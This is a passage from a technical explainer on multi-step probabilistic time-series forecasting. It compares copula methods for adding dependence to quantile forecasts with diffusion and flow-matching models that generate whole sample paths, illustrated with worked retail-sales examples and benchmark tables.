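where $F_h$ is the marginal distribution for step h. If Saturday and Sunday always have the same level, a busy Saturday always comes with a busy Sunday. If Sunday's level is always 1 minus Saturday's, a busy day always comes with a quiet one.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution with those marginals. A forecaster can therefore add a copula to a foundation model's quantiles without changing the forecast for any single day. But the forecaster can't infer the right copula from the quantiles and has to use other information, usually the history of the series.

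The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its levels from correlated normal variables. Only the dependence between days has a Gaussian form, so the sales forecast for each day can still be skewed or have several peaks.

### One forward pass, many paths

In October 2025, Baron and colleagues proposed a Gaussian copula with a single parameter for adding dependence to foundation models' forecasts:

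1. Run the model once to get nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for every step.
2. Turn each set of nine quantiles into a full distribution.
3. Calculate the lag-one autocorrelation ρ of the context, which is the correlation between each value and the next.
4. Build a correlation matrix in which steps i and j have a correlation of $\rho^{|i-j|}$.
5. Draw one normal value per step with these correlations.
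6. Convert each normal value z to a quantile level Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is no greater than z.
7. Read off the forecast for each step at its level. These values form one sample path.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for each further path.

The model runs only in step 1, so extra paths cost almost nothing.

For step 2, they use a method by Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*. Straight lines join neighbouring quantiles, and exponential tails extend beyond the outermost ones. Above the 0.9 quantile, the forecast at level u is

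$$Q(u)=q_{0.9}+(q_{0.9}-q_{0.8})\log_2\frac{0.1}{1-u}.$$

Each time the remaining probability halves, the quantile rises by the gap between the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles. If those two quantiles are 22 and 26 bags, the 0.95 quantile is 30 and the 0.975 quantile is 34. Baron and colleagues make the lower tail approach zero because none of their series can be negative.

The tails are a guess, since the model's output contains no information about them. For a normal distribution, the formula makes them too long, putting the 0.99 quantile 2.74 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33. When Meyer and colleagues added such tails to t0 and tested it on real data, the tails were slightly too short, with about 1.6% of outcomes below the 0.01 quantile and 1.6% above the 0.99 quantile. Still, the error at the 0.01 level was a sixteenth of what it had been when t0 reused its outermost quantile for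 every more extreme level.

Here is one path for Friday to Sunday, with median forecasts of 20, 31 and 15 bags and ρ = 0.8. A simple way to get the right correlations is to start with an independent normal draw for each day and combine them:

$$z_1=\epsilon_1,\qquad z_{h+1}=\rho\,z_h+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\epsilon_{h+1}.$$

| Day | Independent draw ε | Correlated value z | Level | Nearest quantiles | Sales |
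|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 27 (0.8) and 30 (0.9) | 28.2 |
| Saturday | −0.5 | 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.691 | 33 (0.6) and 35 (0.7) | 34.8 |
| Sunday | 2.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.6 | 0.945 | 22 (0.8) and 26 (0.9) | 29.5 |

Friday's level is 41% of the way from 0.8 to 0.9, so its sales are 41% of the way from 27 to 30. Sunday's level is above 0.9, so its value comes from the tail formula. The three days total 92.5 bags, while their medians total 66. With independent draws, Saturday would have had a level of 0.309, making it a slow day between two very busy ones.

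Each correlated value z depends on earlier ones, much like the steps of a rollout, but errors can't build up in the same way. This is because each z is exactly standard normal, however many came before it, and the forecasting model never receives the sampled sales as input.

### Accuracy and speed

Baron and colleagues tested the method on about 105,000 series from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting competitions. The data ranged from hourly to yearly, with horizons of 4 to 48 steps. For each series, they generated ten paths with the copula and ten by autoregressive sampling, using TimesFM, TiRex and the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt.

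CRPS can't detect dependence, so they also used the variogram score. It compares the differences between pairs of steps in the observed path x with those in the sampled paths y:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\Bigl(|x_i-x_j|^{0.5}-\mathbb{E}\,|y_i-y_j|^{0.5}\Bigr)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. In the earlier weekend example, the shop sells 10 or 30 bags each day. Suppose it actually sells 30 on both days. The forecast in which the weather lasts all weekend always has a difference of 0 between the days, so it scores 0. The forecast with independent days has a difference of 20 half the time and scores 10. The forecast in which customers put off their visit until Sunday always has a difference of 20 and scores 40.

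The variogram score also misses some errors. Adding 5 bags to every step of every path doesn't change the score, because all the differences stay the same. A good set of paths therefore needs both a low variogram score and a low CRPS.

The copula paths generally matched or beat the autoregressive ones on the variogram score. Their CRPS was often better too, mainly at longer horizons. These results are medians over the series in each dataset, so a few runaway rollouts can't explain them. (TimesFM had seen M4 data in training, but both sampling methods used the same model.)

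On M4 Daily, with its 14-day horizon, the copula was faster than autoregressive sampling by a factor of 3.7 with Chronos-Bolt, 72.4 with TiRex and 100.4 with TimesFM. Ten autoregressive paths over 14 days take up to 140 passes, while the copula needs one. The speed-ups are less than 140-fold partly because a processor can run several paths at once. The gap would probably be larger with 100 paths per series instead of ten.

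### Does the gain come from avoiding snowballing?

Because the copula leaves the marginal distributions unchanged, its lower CRPS means the one-pass forecasts were more accurate than the distributions autoregressive sampling produced from the same model. Baron and colleagues attribute this gap to snowballing error.

This is plausible, because the two methods use the same distribution for the first step and the gap widens later. But the models were built to forecast many steps per pass, and the test used only the first step of each output. In a 128-step output patch, the first step contributes less than 1% of the training loss. A small error in that step adds little to the loss, but autoregressive sampling uses the first-step forecast repeatedly. A model trained to forecast one step at a time might have produced better paths.

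The test doesn't separate the effect of feedback from this mismatch. To separate them, one could train the same network twice, once for single steps and once for the whole horizon, and sample step by step from both. If the version trained on single steps performed as well as the one-pass forecast, the mismatch would be the main problem.

An older experiment comes close to this. Wen and Torkkola (2019), in *Deep Generative Quantile-Copula Models for Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared a one-pass model with a copula against an autoregressive model that had the same encoder, the part of the network that processes the past. The data were weekly sales of 180,000 Amazon products, with forecasts up to 52 weeks ahead. The table gives the quantile loss relative to an earlier Amazon method:

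| Model | Single weeks, 0.5 quantile | Single weeks, 0.95 quantile | Totals, 0.5 quantile | Totals, 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with copula | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| One pass, independent weeks | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| Autoregressive | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 2.30 |

The autoregressive model did much worse, mostly because its forecasts for distant weeks were too low. It was designed for step-by-step sampling, so the mismatch in the later test can't explain this result. The result still doesn't prove snowballing, because the models were trained separately and the autoregressive one may have been worse even with true values as input.

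Comparing the one-pass models shows the effect of dependence more clearly. Treating the weeks as independent hardly changed the loss for single weeks or for the median total, but it raised the loss for the 0.95 quantile of the total by 79%. This difference would matter to a retailer that orders to a high quantile, but it is barely visible in the weekly scores.

### Earlier copula forecasters

The earlier Amazon method trained a network to forecast totals directly, by adding 235 windows with different starts and lengths to its outputs. This gave good totals without a copula, but in 7% to 9% of cases the forecast for a window was lower than the forecast for part of that window. This inconsistency can't occur in totals from sample paths when sales are never negative, because every total is a sum over the same path.

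Wen and Torkkola's network also produces the copula's correlation matrix, so the dependence can vary with the product and the date. For 52 weeks, the matrix contains 1,326 separate correlations, while the later method of Baron and colleagues uses one coefficient. The network learns the marginals first and then the correlations, which requires training on the company's own data.

*TACTiS-2*, by Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), drops the Gaussian form. Its transformer learns the copula from data and can handle missing values and series recorded at different times. Training the marginals and copula together doesn't work reliably, because the network can fit the joint distribution perfectly while putting part of the marginal forecast in the supposed copula. Ashok and colleagues avoid this by training the marginals as if all values were independent, freezing them, and then training the copula.

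The tests covered five datasets, including electricity use and road traffic, and scored forecasts of the total across all series at each time step. TACTiS-2 had the lowest error on four datasets and beat GPVar, a neural network with a Gaussian copula, on all five. On electricity its error was 0.020, compared with 0.035 for GPVar. The two models also have different marginals, so the gain doesn't come from the copula alone. The score adds up different series at the same moment, so it is a weak test of dependence between one time step and the next.

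The learned copula brings back a form of feedback because it applies the chain rule to quantile levels, drawing each level given the ones before it. A path of n values therefore takes n sequential draws. If the copula is valid, these draws can't distort the marginals. But Ashok and colleagues prove validity only for a network with unlimited capacity and data, so in practice small errors could still build up.

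### How much one correlation can do

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, isolated the effect of dependence by giving all methods the same set of values for each step. The methods differed only in how they assigned those values to paths, so CRPS for each step was identical. The test used Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks from fev-bench, each with several related series.

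With 100 paths, the one-coefficient copula lowered the variogram score between time steps by about 22% compared with independent draws, and it helped on all 14 tasks. It also reduced the CRPS for the highest value in the whole forecast by 25%. The energy score, which extends CRPS to whole paths, improved by less than 3%, so it is much less sensitive to errors in the dependence between time steps.

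Choi and colleagues also replaced the coefficient estimated from each series' history with a fixed number:

| Coefficient ρ | Reduction in variogram score between steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 20.3% |
| 0.99 | 14.6% |
| Estimated from history | 21.5% |

Using a coefficient of 0.9 for everything worked almost as well as estimating it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from assuming that neighbouring steps are strongly related, not from measuring how strongly.

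One reason may be that the historical autocorrelation measures how past values are related, while the copula should describe how forecast errors are related. In the earlier series, with a coefficient of 0.9 and noise of variance 1, the errors on days 1 and 2 would have a correlation of 0.67, not 0.9, even if the one-pass forecasts were perfect. The correlation is lower because day 2 adds new noise with the same variance as day 1's. The seven-day total has a true standard deviation of 9.5, compared with 10.3 from the copula and 4.4 from independent draws, so the copula is slightly too wide but far more accurate than independent draws.

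A trend causes a larger error. Suppose sales have risen by 1 bag a day for 100 days, with independent daily noise that has a standard deviation of 5 bags. The rise alone produces an autocorrelation of about 0.97 between neighbouring days. But a model that has learned the trend makes independent errors, so the weekly total should have a standard deviation of 13 bags. The copula gives 34, and the shop would order far too much. Removing the trend before estimating ρ would fix this case.

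**Seasonal dependence** doesn't fit the formula either. If an office near the shop reopens, sales at 8 a.m. will be higher than forecast both today and tomorrow. But with ρ = 0.8, the copula gives hours 24 steps apart a correlation of 0.005, which makes them practically independent.

Dependence can also change over time. For example, a lasting heatwave may make daily electricity loads move together for a week even if they were only loosely related in spring. Choi and colleagues warn that a copula estimated from history may fail after such a change, and Besher and colleagues list uncertainty about evolving dependence among the field's unresolved problems.

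The Gaussian form itself is a problem in the tails. With a correlation of 0.8, if one day exceeds its 0.99 quantile, the next day has about a 38% chance of exceeding its own, and this probability falls towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend a Student-t copula where joint extremes matter. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, the probability levels off at 49%. This could matter to a dam operator, for whom several extreme days in a row are much worse than one.

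### Borrowing dependence from past errors

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts can avoid choosing a formula. The Schaake shuffle, a method from weather forecasting, copies the pattern of earlier errors. To make 200 paths over 24 hours:

1. Take 200 evenly spaced quantiles from each hour's forecast.
2. Select 200 past forecasts and record their error in each of the 24 hours.
3. Rank the 200 errors within each hour.
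4. Build each path from one past forecast, using the quantile with the same rank as its error in every hour.

If one past forecast had the third-largest of the 200 errors in every morning hour, the matching path gets the third-highest quantile in each of those hours. Past errors determine only how the quantiles are ordered across the paths, so the spread still comes from the current forecast.

Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, compared this with other methods on the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors. A one-pass network supplied the quantiles. They checked where the real peak and the real largest hourly rise fell among the simulated ones. If the paths are realistic, these positions are evenly spread, and the distance from an even spread is 0. The cost is that of holding reserve power to cover the highest excess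 over the scheduled load in the next 24 hours, plus a penalty for any shortfall:

| Method | Distance for peaks | Distance for hourly rises | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.002 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.935 |
| Past errors added to the median | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.026 |
| Schaake shuffle | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.896 |

The Gaussian copula fixed most of the error in peaks but much less of the error in rises. It used one correlation matrix, estimated in July, for both calm and volatile periods. Independent draws led to too much reserve, as in the example of the shop's busiest day, and the operator ran short in only 3.3% of cases when the target was 10%. Adding past errors to the median gave realistic rises but the highest cost, because the reserve hardly changed with how uncertain the current forecast was.

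The shuffle had no such advantage in Choi and colleagues' test, where it reduced the variogram score by 20%, slightly less than the one-coefficient copula did. Their version took its ranks from past values of the series rather than forecast errors, and some series had only a few distinct stretches to copy. A shop that has just started using a foundation model also lacks a record of forecast errors, although it could build one by forecasting past weeks.

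### Learning the correlation

Baron and colleagues also trained small networks to choose the copula's coefficient from recent values. They trained the networks on six datasets to minimise the variogram score of 20 paths over 8 steps. The most promising one, a small recurrent network, beat the simple autocorrelation on three of the four M3 datasets. The networks were trained only on Chronos-Bolt's forecasts but often improved results for the other models by a similar amount, so a forecaster might be able to train one network and reuse it with other models.

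A second version adds a parameter β for noise that affects only one step:

$$r_{ij}=(1-\beta)\,\rho^{|i-j|}\quad\text{for } i\neq j.$$

With β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.95, neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.48 and days a week apart have a correlation of 0.35. A single coefficient that matches the first correlation would give 0.005 for days a week apart. This slower decay could suit a shop whose sales jump around from day to day but stay above or below normal for weeks. It brought no improvement in the tests. Baron and colleagues suspect that the networks need more training data and longer horizons, and over only 8 steps there is little slow dependence to learn.

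## Can a model generate the whole trajectory at once?

A model can also learn the dependence between steps itself and generate complete sample paths, rather than have a copula add dependence to its quantiles afterward. Most recent models that do this use diffusion or flow matching, two related methods that first succeeded with images and sound. They start with one random number for each step of the horizon and change all the numbers together over several forward passes until they form a plausible future. In a daily sales forecast, no day's value is final until the last pass, so the model can adjust Saturday's value to fit Sunday's.

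### From noise to a forecast

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Each training example mixes a real week of sales, $x^{(0)}$, with random noise ε:

$$x^{(n)}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x^{(0)}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_n$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as n rises, so at the highest n almost none of the real week is left. The network receives the noisy week, the noise level n and the context, and learns to predict ε. To forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise in each pass. This classical method takes tens to hundreds of passes, according to Chen and Wang.

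Flow matching can take far fewer steps. It joins the noise z to the real week y with a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)z+ty$, where t runs from 0 to 1. The velocity along this line is the constant y − z, and the network learns to predict it from $x_t$, t and the context. Many lines cross at the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there.

Take the weekend with lasting weather, when the shop sells either 10 bags on both days or 30 on both. Suppose the noise has a mean of 20 bags and a standard deviation of 10. A perfectly trained model that makes four equal moves, starting from noise values of 29 and 17, gives:

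| Pass | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 26.8 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

At the start, the noise could become either weekend, so the first pass moves both days towards the average of 20. But the two values add up to more than 40, which makes a busy weekend slightly more likely from the second pass on, and the later passes raise both days to 30. If the starting values had been 11 and 23, both days would have ended at 10.

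A single pass would have used the first velocity for the whole distance and ended at 20 bags for both days, a combination that never occurs. An ordinary flow model therefore needs several passes.

These models also feed the output of each pass into the next, so a mistake in an early pass can affect later ones. But the number of passes doesn't grow with the horizon, and each pass can revise the forecast for every day.

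### What the models generate together

Rasul, Seward and colleagues (2021) used diffusion inside a rollout rather than to replace it in *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. Their model, TimeGrad, generates the values of many related series for a single time step in 100 denoising passes. It feeds those values into a recurrent network, then starts again from fresh noise for the next step. A path of 24 hourly steps therefore takes 2,400 passes in a row. TimeGrad captures how the series depend on each other at each moment, but between time steps it works like DeepAR, and its errors can snowball. *Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion* (2025) identifies error accumulation and inefficiency as TimeGrad's weaknesses over long horizons.

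In *CSDI*, Tashiro, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a model to fill in missing values by hiding some of the observed values and having it reconstruct them from the rest. To forecast, the model treats the whole horizon as missing and generates every step of every series together in 50 passes. The context stays free of noise throughout.

Tashiro and colleagues compared CSDI with TimeGrad's published results on five datasets. CSDI had a lower error on electricity use (0.017 against 0.021) and road traffic (0.020 against 0.044). The differences on solar power, taxi rides and Wikipedia page views were within the margin of error. The comparison is weak evidence about feedback, because the two models use different networks and the horizons were only 24 or 30 steps. As in the TACTiS-2 tests, the score also measured only the forecast of the total across series at each step.

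*Flow Matching with Gaussian Process Priors for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Kollovieh, Lienen and colleagues, 2024) introduces TSFlow, which uses flow matching to generate the whole horizon of a single series. TSFlow replaces the usual independent noise with noise in which neighbouring steps are already correlated. In one version, the correlation falls exponentially with the gap between steps, as in the one-coefficient copula. For forecasting, TSFlow also conditions the noise on the context, so it starts from a rough forecast.

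When TSFlow generated series without context, correlated noise with 4 passes worked about as well on most datasets as independent noise with 16. In forecasting, the version using noise with exponentially falling correlation had a lower CRPS than DeepAR on all eight datasets, by 4% to 38%. The choice of noise made little difference to CRPS on most datasets, but CRPS doesn't measure how well a model captures dependence between steps.

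Sundial, a foundation model from Tsinghua University, generates only a patch of the trajectory at a time. According to *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), it uses flow matching to model the distribution of the next patch and was trained on about a trillion time points. *SIFT* (2026) notes that Sundial can represent arbitrary distributions and generate several probable futures. The steps within a patch are consistent with each other, which solves the problem of independent draws, but forecasting beyond that patch still requires feeding the model's output back in as input.

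| Model | What it generates together | Passes per path | Feedback between time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGrad | One step of all series | 100 per step | After every step |
| CSDI | All steps of all series | 50 | None |
| TSFlow | All steps of one series | 32 | None |
| Sundial | One block of one series | 50 per block | After every block |

### One noise sample for every lead time

A model can also produce a coherent path without generating all its steps in the same pass. Andrae, Landelius and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Ensemble Weather Forecasting with Diffusion Models*, trained a weather model that takes the lead time as an input. It can forecast the weather 6 hours or 10 days ahead from today's weather, without forecasting the states in between. Forecasts made from different noise would not form a coherent path, so the method uses the same starting noise for every lead time.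 The rest of the process is deterministic, so similar lead times give similar weather. All lead times can run in parallel.

The shared noise makes the path too predictable. In principle, one could recover the noise from the state at one lead time and use it to compute the state at every other lead time, whereas real weather can develop in different ways from the same state. Andrae and colleagues fix this by letting the noise drift from one lead time to the next, following the same recursion as the normal values in the one-coefficient copula. This changes how the states at different lead times depend on each other but not the forecast for any single lead time.

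They tested several versions with the same network architecture on global weather at a coarse resolution. The table gives CRPS for geopotential at 500 hPa, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns:

| Method | Rounds of feedback in 10 days | CRPS, day 5 | CRPS, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout in 6-hour steps | 39 | 288 | 392 |
| Every lead time directly | 0 | 321 | 407 |
| Rollout in 24-hour steps, with direct forecasts in between | 9 | 257 | 355 |
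| Rollout in 24-hour steps only | 9 | 243 | 335 |

Reducing the feedback from 39 rounds to 9 lowered the error by about 10%, with forecasts still spaced 6 hours apart. Removing feedback completely made the forecasts worse than the 6-hour rollout. Andrae and colleagues attribute this to the weak relationship between today's weather and the weather many days ahead, which is hard to learn directly. A larger network could narrow the gap, because the direct model had to learn 40 lead times with 3.5 million parameters, while the hybrid had to learn 4. The hybrid also took 8 seconds per path instead of 32.

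### PathFM

PathFM, a foundation model that researchers at Amazon and Caltech released in October 2026, generates whole paths for several related series at once. It has versions with 126 million and 300 million parameters. Training used contexts of up to 8,192 steps and horizons of up to 480.

The objective is flow matching, as in the weekend example. With Z as the noise and Y as the true future, after rescaling, the network v minimises

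$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|v(X_t,t;\text{context})-(Y-Z)\bigr\|^2,\qquad X_t=(1-t)Z+tY.$$

The resulting model needs about ten passes per path. A second stage of training, called distillation, reduces this to one or two:

1. Freeze the trained model as a teacher, and divide the way from noise to forecast into 20 intervals.
2. Train a copy, the student, to predict the velocities for many intervals, or all 20, in a single pass.
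3. For a chosen interval, add up the student's predicted moves before it, and calculate the teacher's velocity at the point they lead to.
4. Adjust the student's prediction for that interval towards the teacher's velocity.

In the weekend example, the student would learn that noise of 29 and 17 leads to a busy weekend, so it could produce that forecast directly instead of the average. On fev-bench, the student was about as accurate with one pass as the teacher with ten.

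Needing so few passes also makes it practical to train on the forecasts themselves. A third stage generates eight paths, calculates their CRPS at each step and adjusts the model to reduce it. PathFM's CRPS estimate leaves out the usual comparison of each path with itself, which would understate the spread by an eighth and encourage paths that are too similar. Adding the energy score of whole paths to this stage brought no measurable gain, and adding CRPS for the mean and maximum of each path made the path scores slightly worse.

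The last speed-up comes from sharing the context between paths. As in the method of Hassan and colleagues, the network's deeper layers let the future use the context but not the reverse, so all paths can share one cached copy. The model can also process many paths together. In a test with 16 series at a time, this packing cut the ten-pass teacher's time from 2.66 to 0.83 seconds, and caching the deeper layers as well cut it only to 0.80. The two-pass student took 0.20 seconds without the deeper cache. Packing and distillation therefore account for nearly all of the speed-up.

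The smaller PathFM produces 32 paths of 288 steps in 52 milliseconds on an L4 GPU, while Sundial takes 70 milliseconds. Chronos-2 takes 23 milliseconds and TimesFM-3 takes 161, both with independent draws from their quantiles. The larger PathFM takes about twice as long as the smaller one but is still faster than TimesFM-3.

### Scoring whole paths

To measure dependence as well as marginal accuracy, *PathFM* introduces a benchmark called fps-bench. It uses 94 of the 100 fev-bench tasks and six scores. One is the energy score, which replaces the absolute difference in CRPS with the distance between whole paths:

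$$\mathrm{ES}(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-X'\|,$$

where X and X′ are independent paths from the forecast P and y is the observed path. Suppose the shop sells 30 bags on both days of the weekend. The energy score is 7.1 for the forecast with lasting weather, 8.5 for independent days and 12.9 for customers who put off their visit. The ranking is the same as under the variogram score, but the differences are proportionally much smaller.

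The other scores are the variogram score, an energy score for step-to-step changes, and CRPS for three quantities: the total, the highest value, and the first time the path exceeds its recent maximum. The benchmark divides each score by the seasonal naive forecast's score and takes the geometric mean over tasks and scores. The path skill is 1 minus this mean, so higher is better.

Quantile models need added dependence to take part. *PathFM* tried eight ways of adding it, each with two kinds of tails. The best for TimesFM-3 was the one-coefficient copula of Baron and colleagues, with exponential tails:

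| Score | PathFM, 300 million | TimesFM-3 with copula |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.4995 | 0.5061 |
| Energy score of changes | 0.4595 | 0.4574 |
| Variogram score | 0.6305 | 0.6171 |
| CRPS of the total | 0.5476 | 0.5586 |
| CRPS of the highest value | 0.5234 | 0.4860 |
| CRPS of the first crossing | 0.5924 | 0.6171 |
| **Path skill** | **0.5458** | **0.5446** |

### What the near-tie means

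The difference in path skill is 0.0011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0100 to 0.0129, so the benchmark doesn't establish whether PathFM or TimesFM-3 is better overall. Which model scores higher also depends on how the paths are drawn. These results use 32 paths with evenly spread starting noise, which reduces sampling error. TimesFM-3 is slightly ahead with 32 ordinary random draws, while PathFM is ahead with 2,000, though the confidence interval for that difference also includes zero.

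The method of adding dependence affects the score much more than the choice between these two models. With independent draws, TimesFM-3 scores at most 0.492, well below either result in the table. More elaborate copulas score lower than the one-coefficient version.

Two differences between the tied models also roughly cancel out. TimesFM-3 has better marginal forecasts, with a fev-bench skill of 49.0 against 47.4, while PathFM captures the dependence between steps better. To measure the benefit of this dependence, *PathFM* kept all the values the model had generated for each step and changed only how they were joined into paths. Skill was 0.552 for the original paths, 0.532 for paths joined by the one-coefficient copula, and 0.467 for paths joined at random. The copula therefore recovers about three-quarters of the benefit of the learned dependence. The remaining gap of 0.020 is statistically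 significant (interval 0.015 to 0.027).

A shop that already has good quantiles and a long sales record therefore has little to gain, on average, from switching to a model that generates paths. Its weekly order depends mostly on the total, which TimesFM-3 with the copula forecast slightly better. PathFM was better at forecasting the highest value, which matters more to the power company choosing a transformer. A forecaster could also try to combine the two models' strengths by arranging TimesFM-3's quantiles in the order of PathFM's paths, much as the Schaake shuffle does with past errors.

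PathFM's clearest advantage is on short records. When both models received only the last 64 steps, its path skill was 0.434 against 0.403, a significant difference. With 8,192 steps, the difference was 0.007 and not significant. *PathFM* attributes this to the copula needing a long history to estimate its coefficient. That is plausible, but the test also shortened the context for the marginal forecasts, so it doesn't separate the two effects. If estimating the coefficient is the problem, fixing it at a value such as 0.9 might remove part of the gap, since a fixed value worked nearly as well as an estimated one in Choi and colleagues' test.

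A model that generates whole paths can still get their spread wrong. With 512 paths, PathFM's 90% intervals contained 86.5% of outcomes. If the shop set its safety stock from these paths, it would run out somewhat more often than planned.

### When the horizon is longer than a block

PathFM avoids feedback within a block, but for longer horizons it continues each path block by block, so an error in one block can affect the next. The fev-bench horizons are at most 288 steps, well within PathFM's training range, so the benchmark provides little evidence about this kind of error.

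*PathFM* tests longer rollouts on chaotic systems, where small differences grow until the forecast no longer tracks the true path. If every step amplifies an error by 10%, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 72 steps. No model can follow the exact path beyond that range, but a good one can still produce paths that move like the real system and visit the same states with the same frequency.

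The test covered 135 systems and used a separate version of PathFM that was trained on chaotic data and generates 256 steps at a time. Each long rollout had 4,096 steps, so PathFM fed its output back in 15 times. The researchers compared it with Chronos and Chronos-2, which they adapted to the same data, and with Panda, a model pretrained only on synthetic chaotic systems. In these rollouts, PathFM and Chronos fed back random samples, while Chronos-2 and Panda fed back point forecasts.

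The point errors in the table compare forecasts with the true path. The other columns measure how far the distribution of states in the long rollouts is from the real one, in standard deviations, and how much the rollouts' 64-step segments differ from real ones. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Point error, 64 steps | Point error, 512 steps | Distance between distributions | Unlikeness of segments |
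|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 24.8 | 47.2 | 0.41 | 16.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 21.1 | 40.1 | 9.69 | 11.1 |
| Panda | 19.1 | 41.2 | 0.59 | 10.0 |
| PathFM, ten passes | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| PathFM, two passes | 16.7 | 35.0 | 0.32 | 6.6 |
| Another real path | | | 0.05 | 1.0 |

PathFM's error was already 14% below Panda's at 64 steps, before either model had fed its predictions back as input, and 16% below at 512 steps. Its lead in point accuracy therefore doesn't come mainly from handling feedback better.

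The effect of feeding back point forecasts is clearer in the long rollouts. Once the exact path is unpredictable, the best point forecast is close to the average state. A chaotic system may rarely be in that state, but the model treats it as an observation and continues from there. On the Lorenz system, Panda's and Chronos-2's forecasts both collapsed to the centre, while PathFM's sampled path kept circling and switching sides. Collapse alone can't explain Chronos-2's average distance of 9.69, because a forecast that never leaves the centre would score only about 0.8 if the states were normally distributed. Some of its rollouts must have run far outside the real range.

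The original Chronos's results support the same explanation. It had the largest point errors, yet its distribution of states was closer to the real one than Chronos-2's or Panda's, probably because it fed back samples. PathFM did better still, but part of its lead may come from training, since it had about 2 million updates on chaotic data, compared with 7,000 for adapting Chronos and 40,000 for Chronos-2. On the 30 systems missing from PathFM's training data, the distance between its distribution and the real one was 0.30, only slightly better than Chronos's 0.33.

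Even PathFM's rollouts remain easy to distinguish from real paths, which have a distance of 0.05 and a segment score of 1. The two-pass version does worse than the ten-pass version on every measure, although distillation barely reduced performance on fev-bench. *PathFM* suggests that chaotic systems amplify the small errors from distillation as the model feeds one block into the next.
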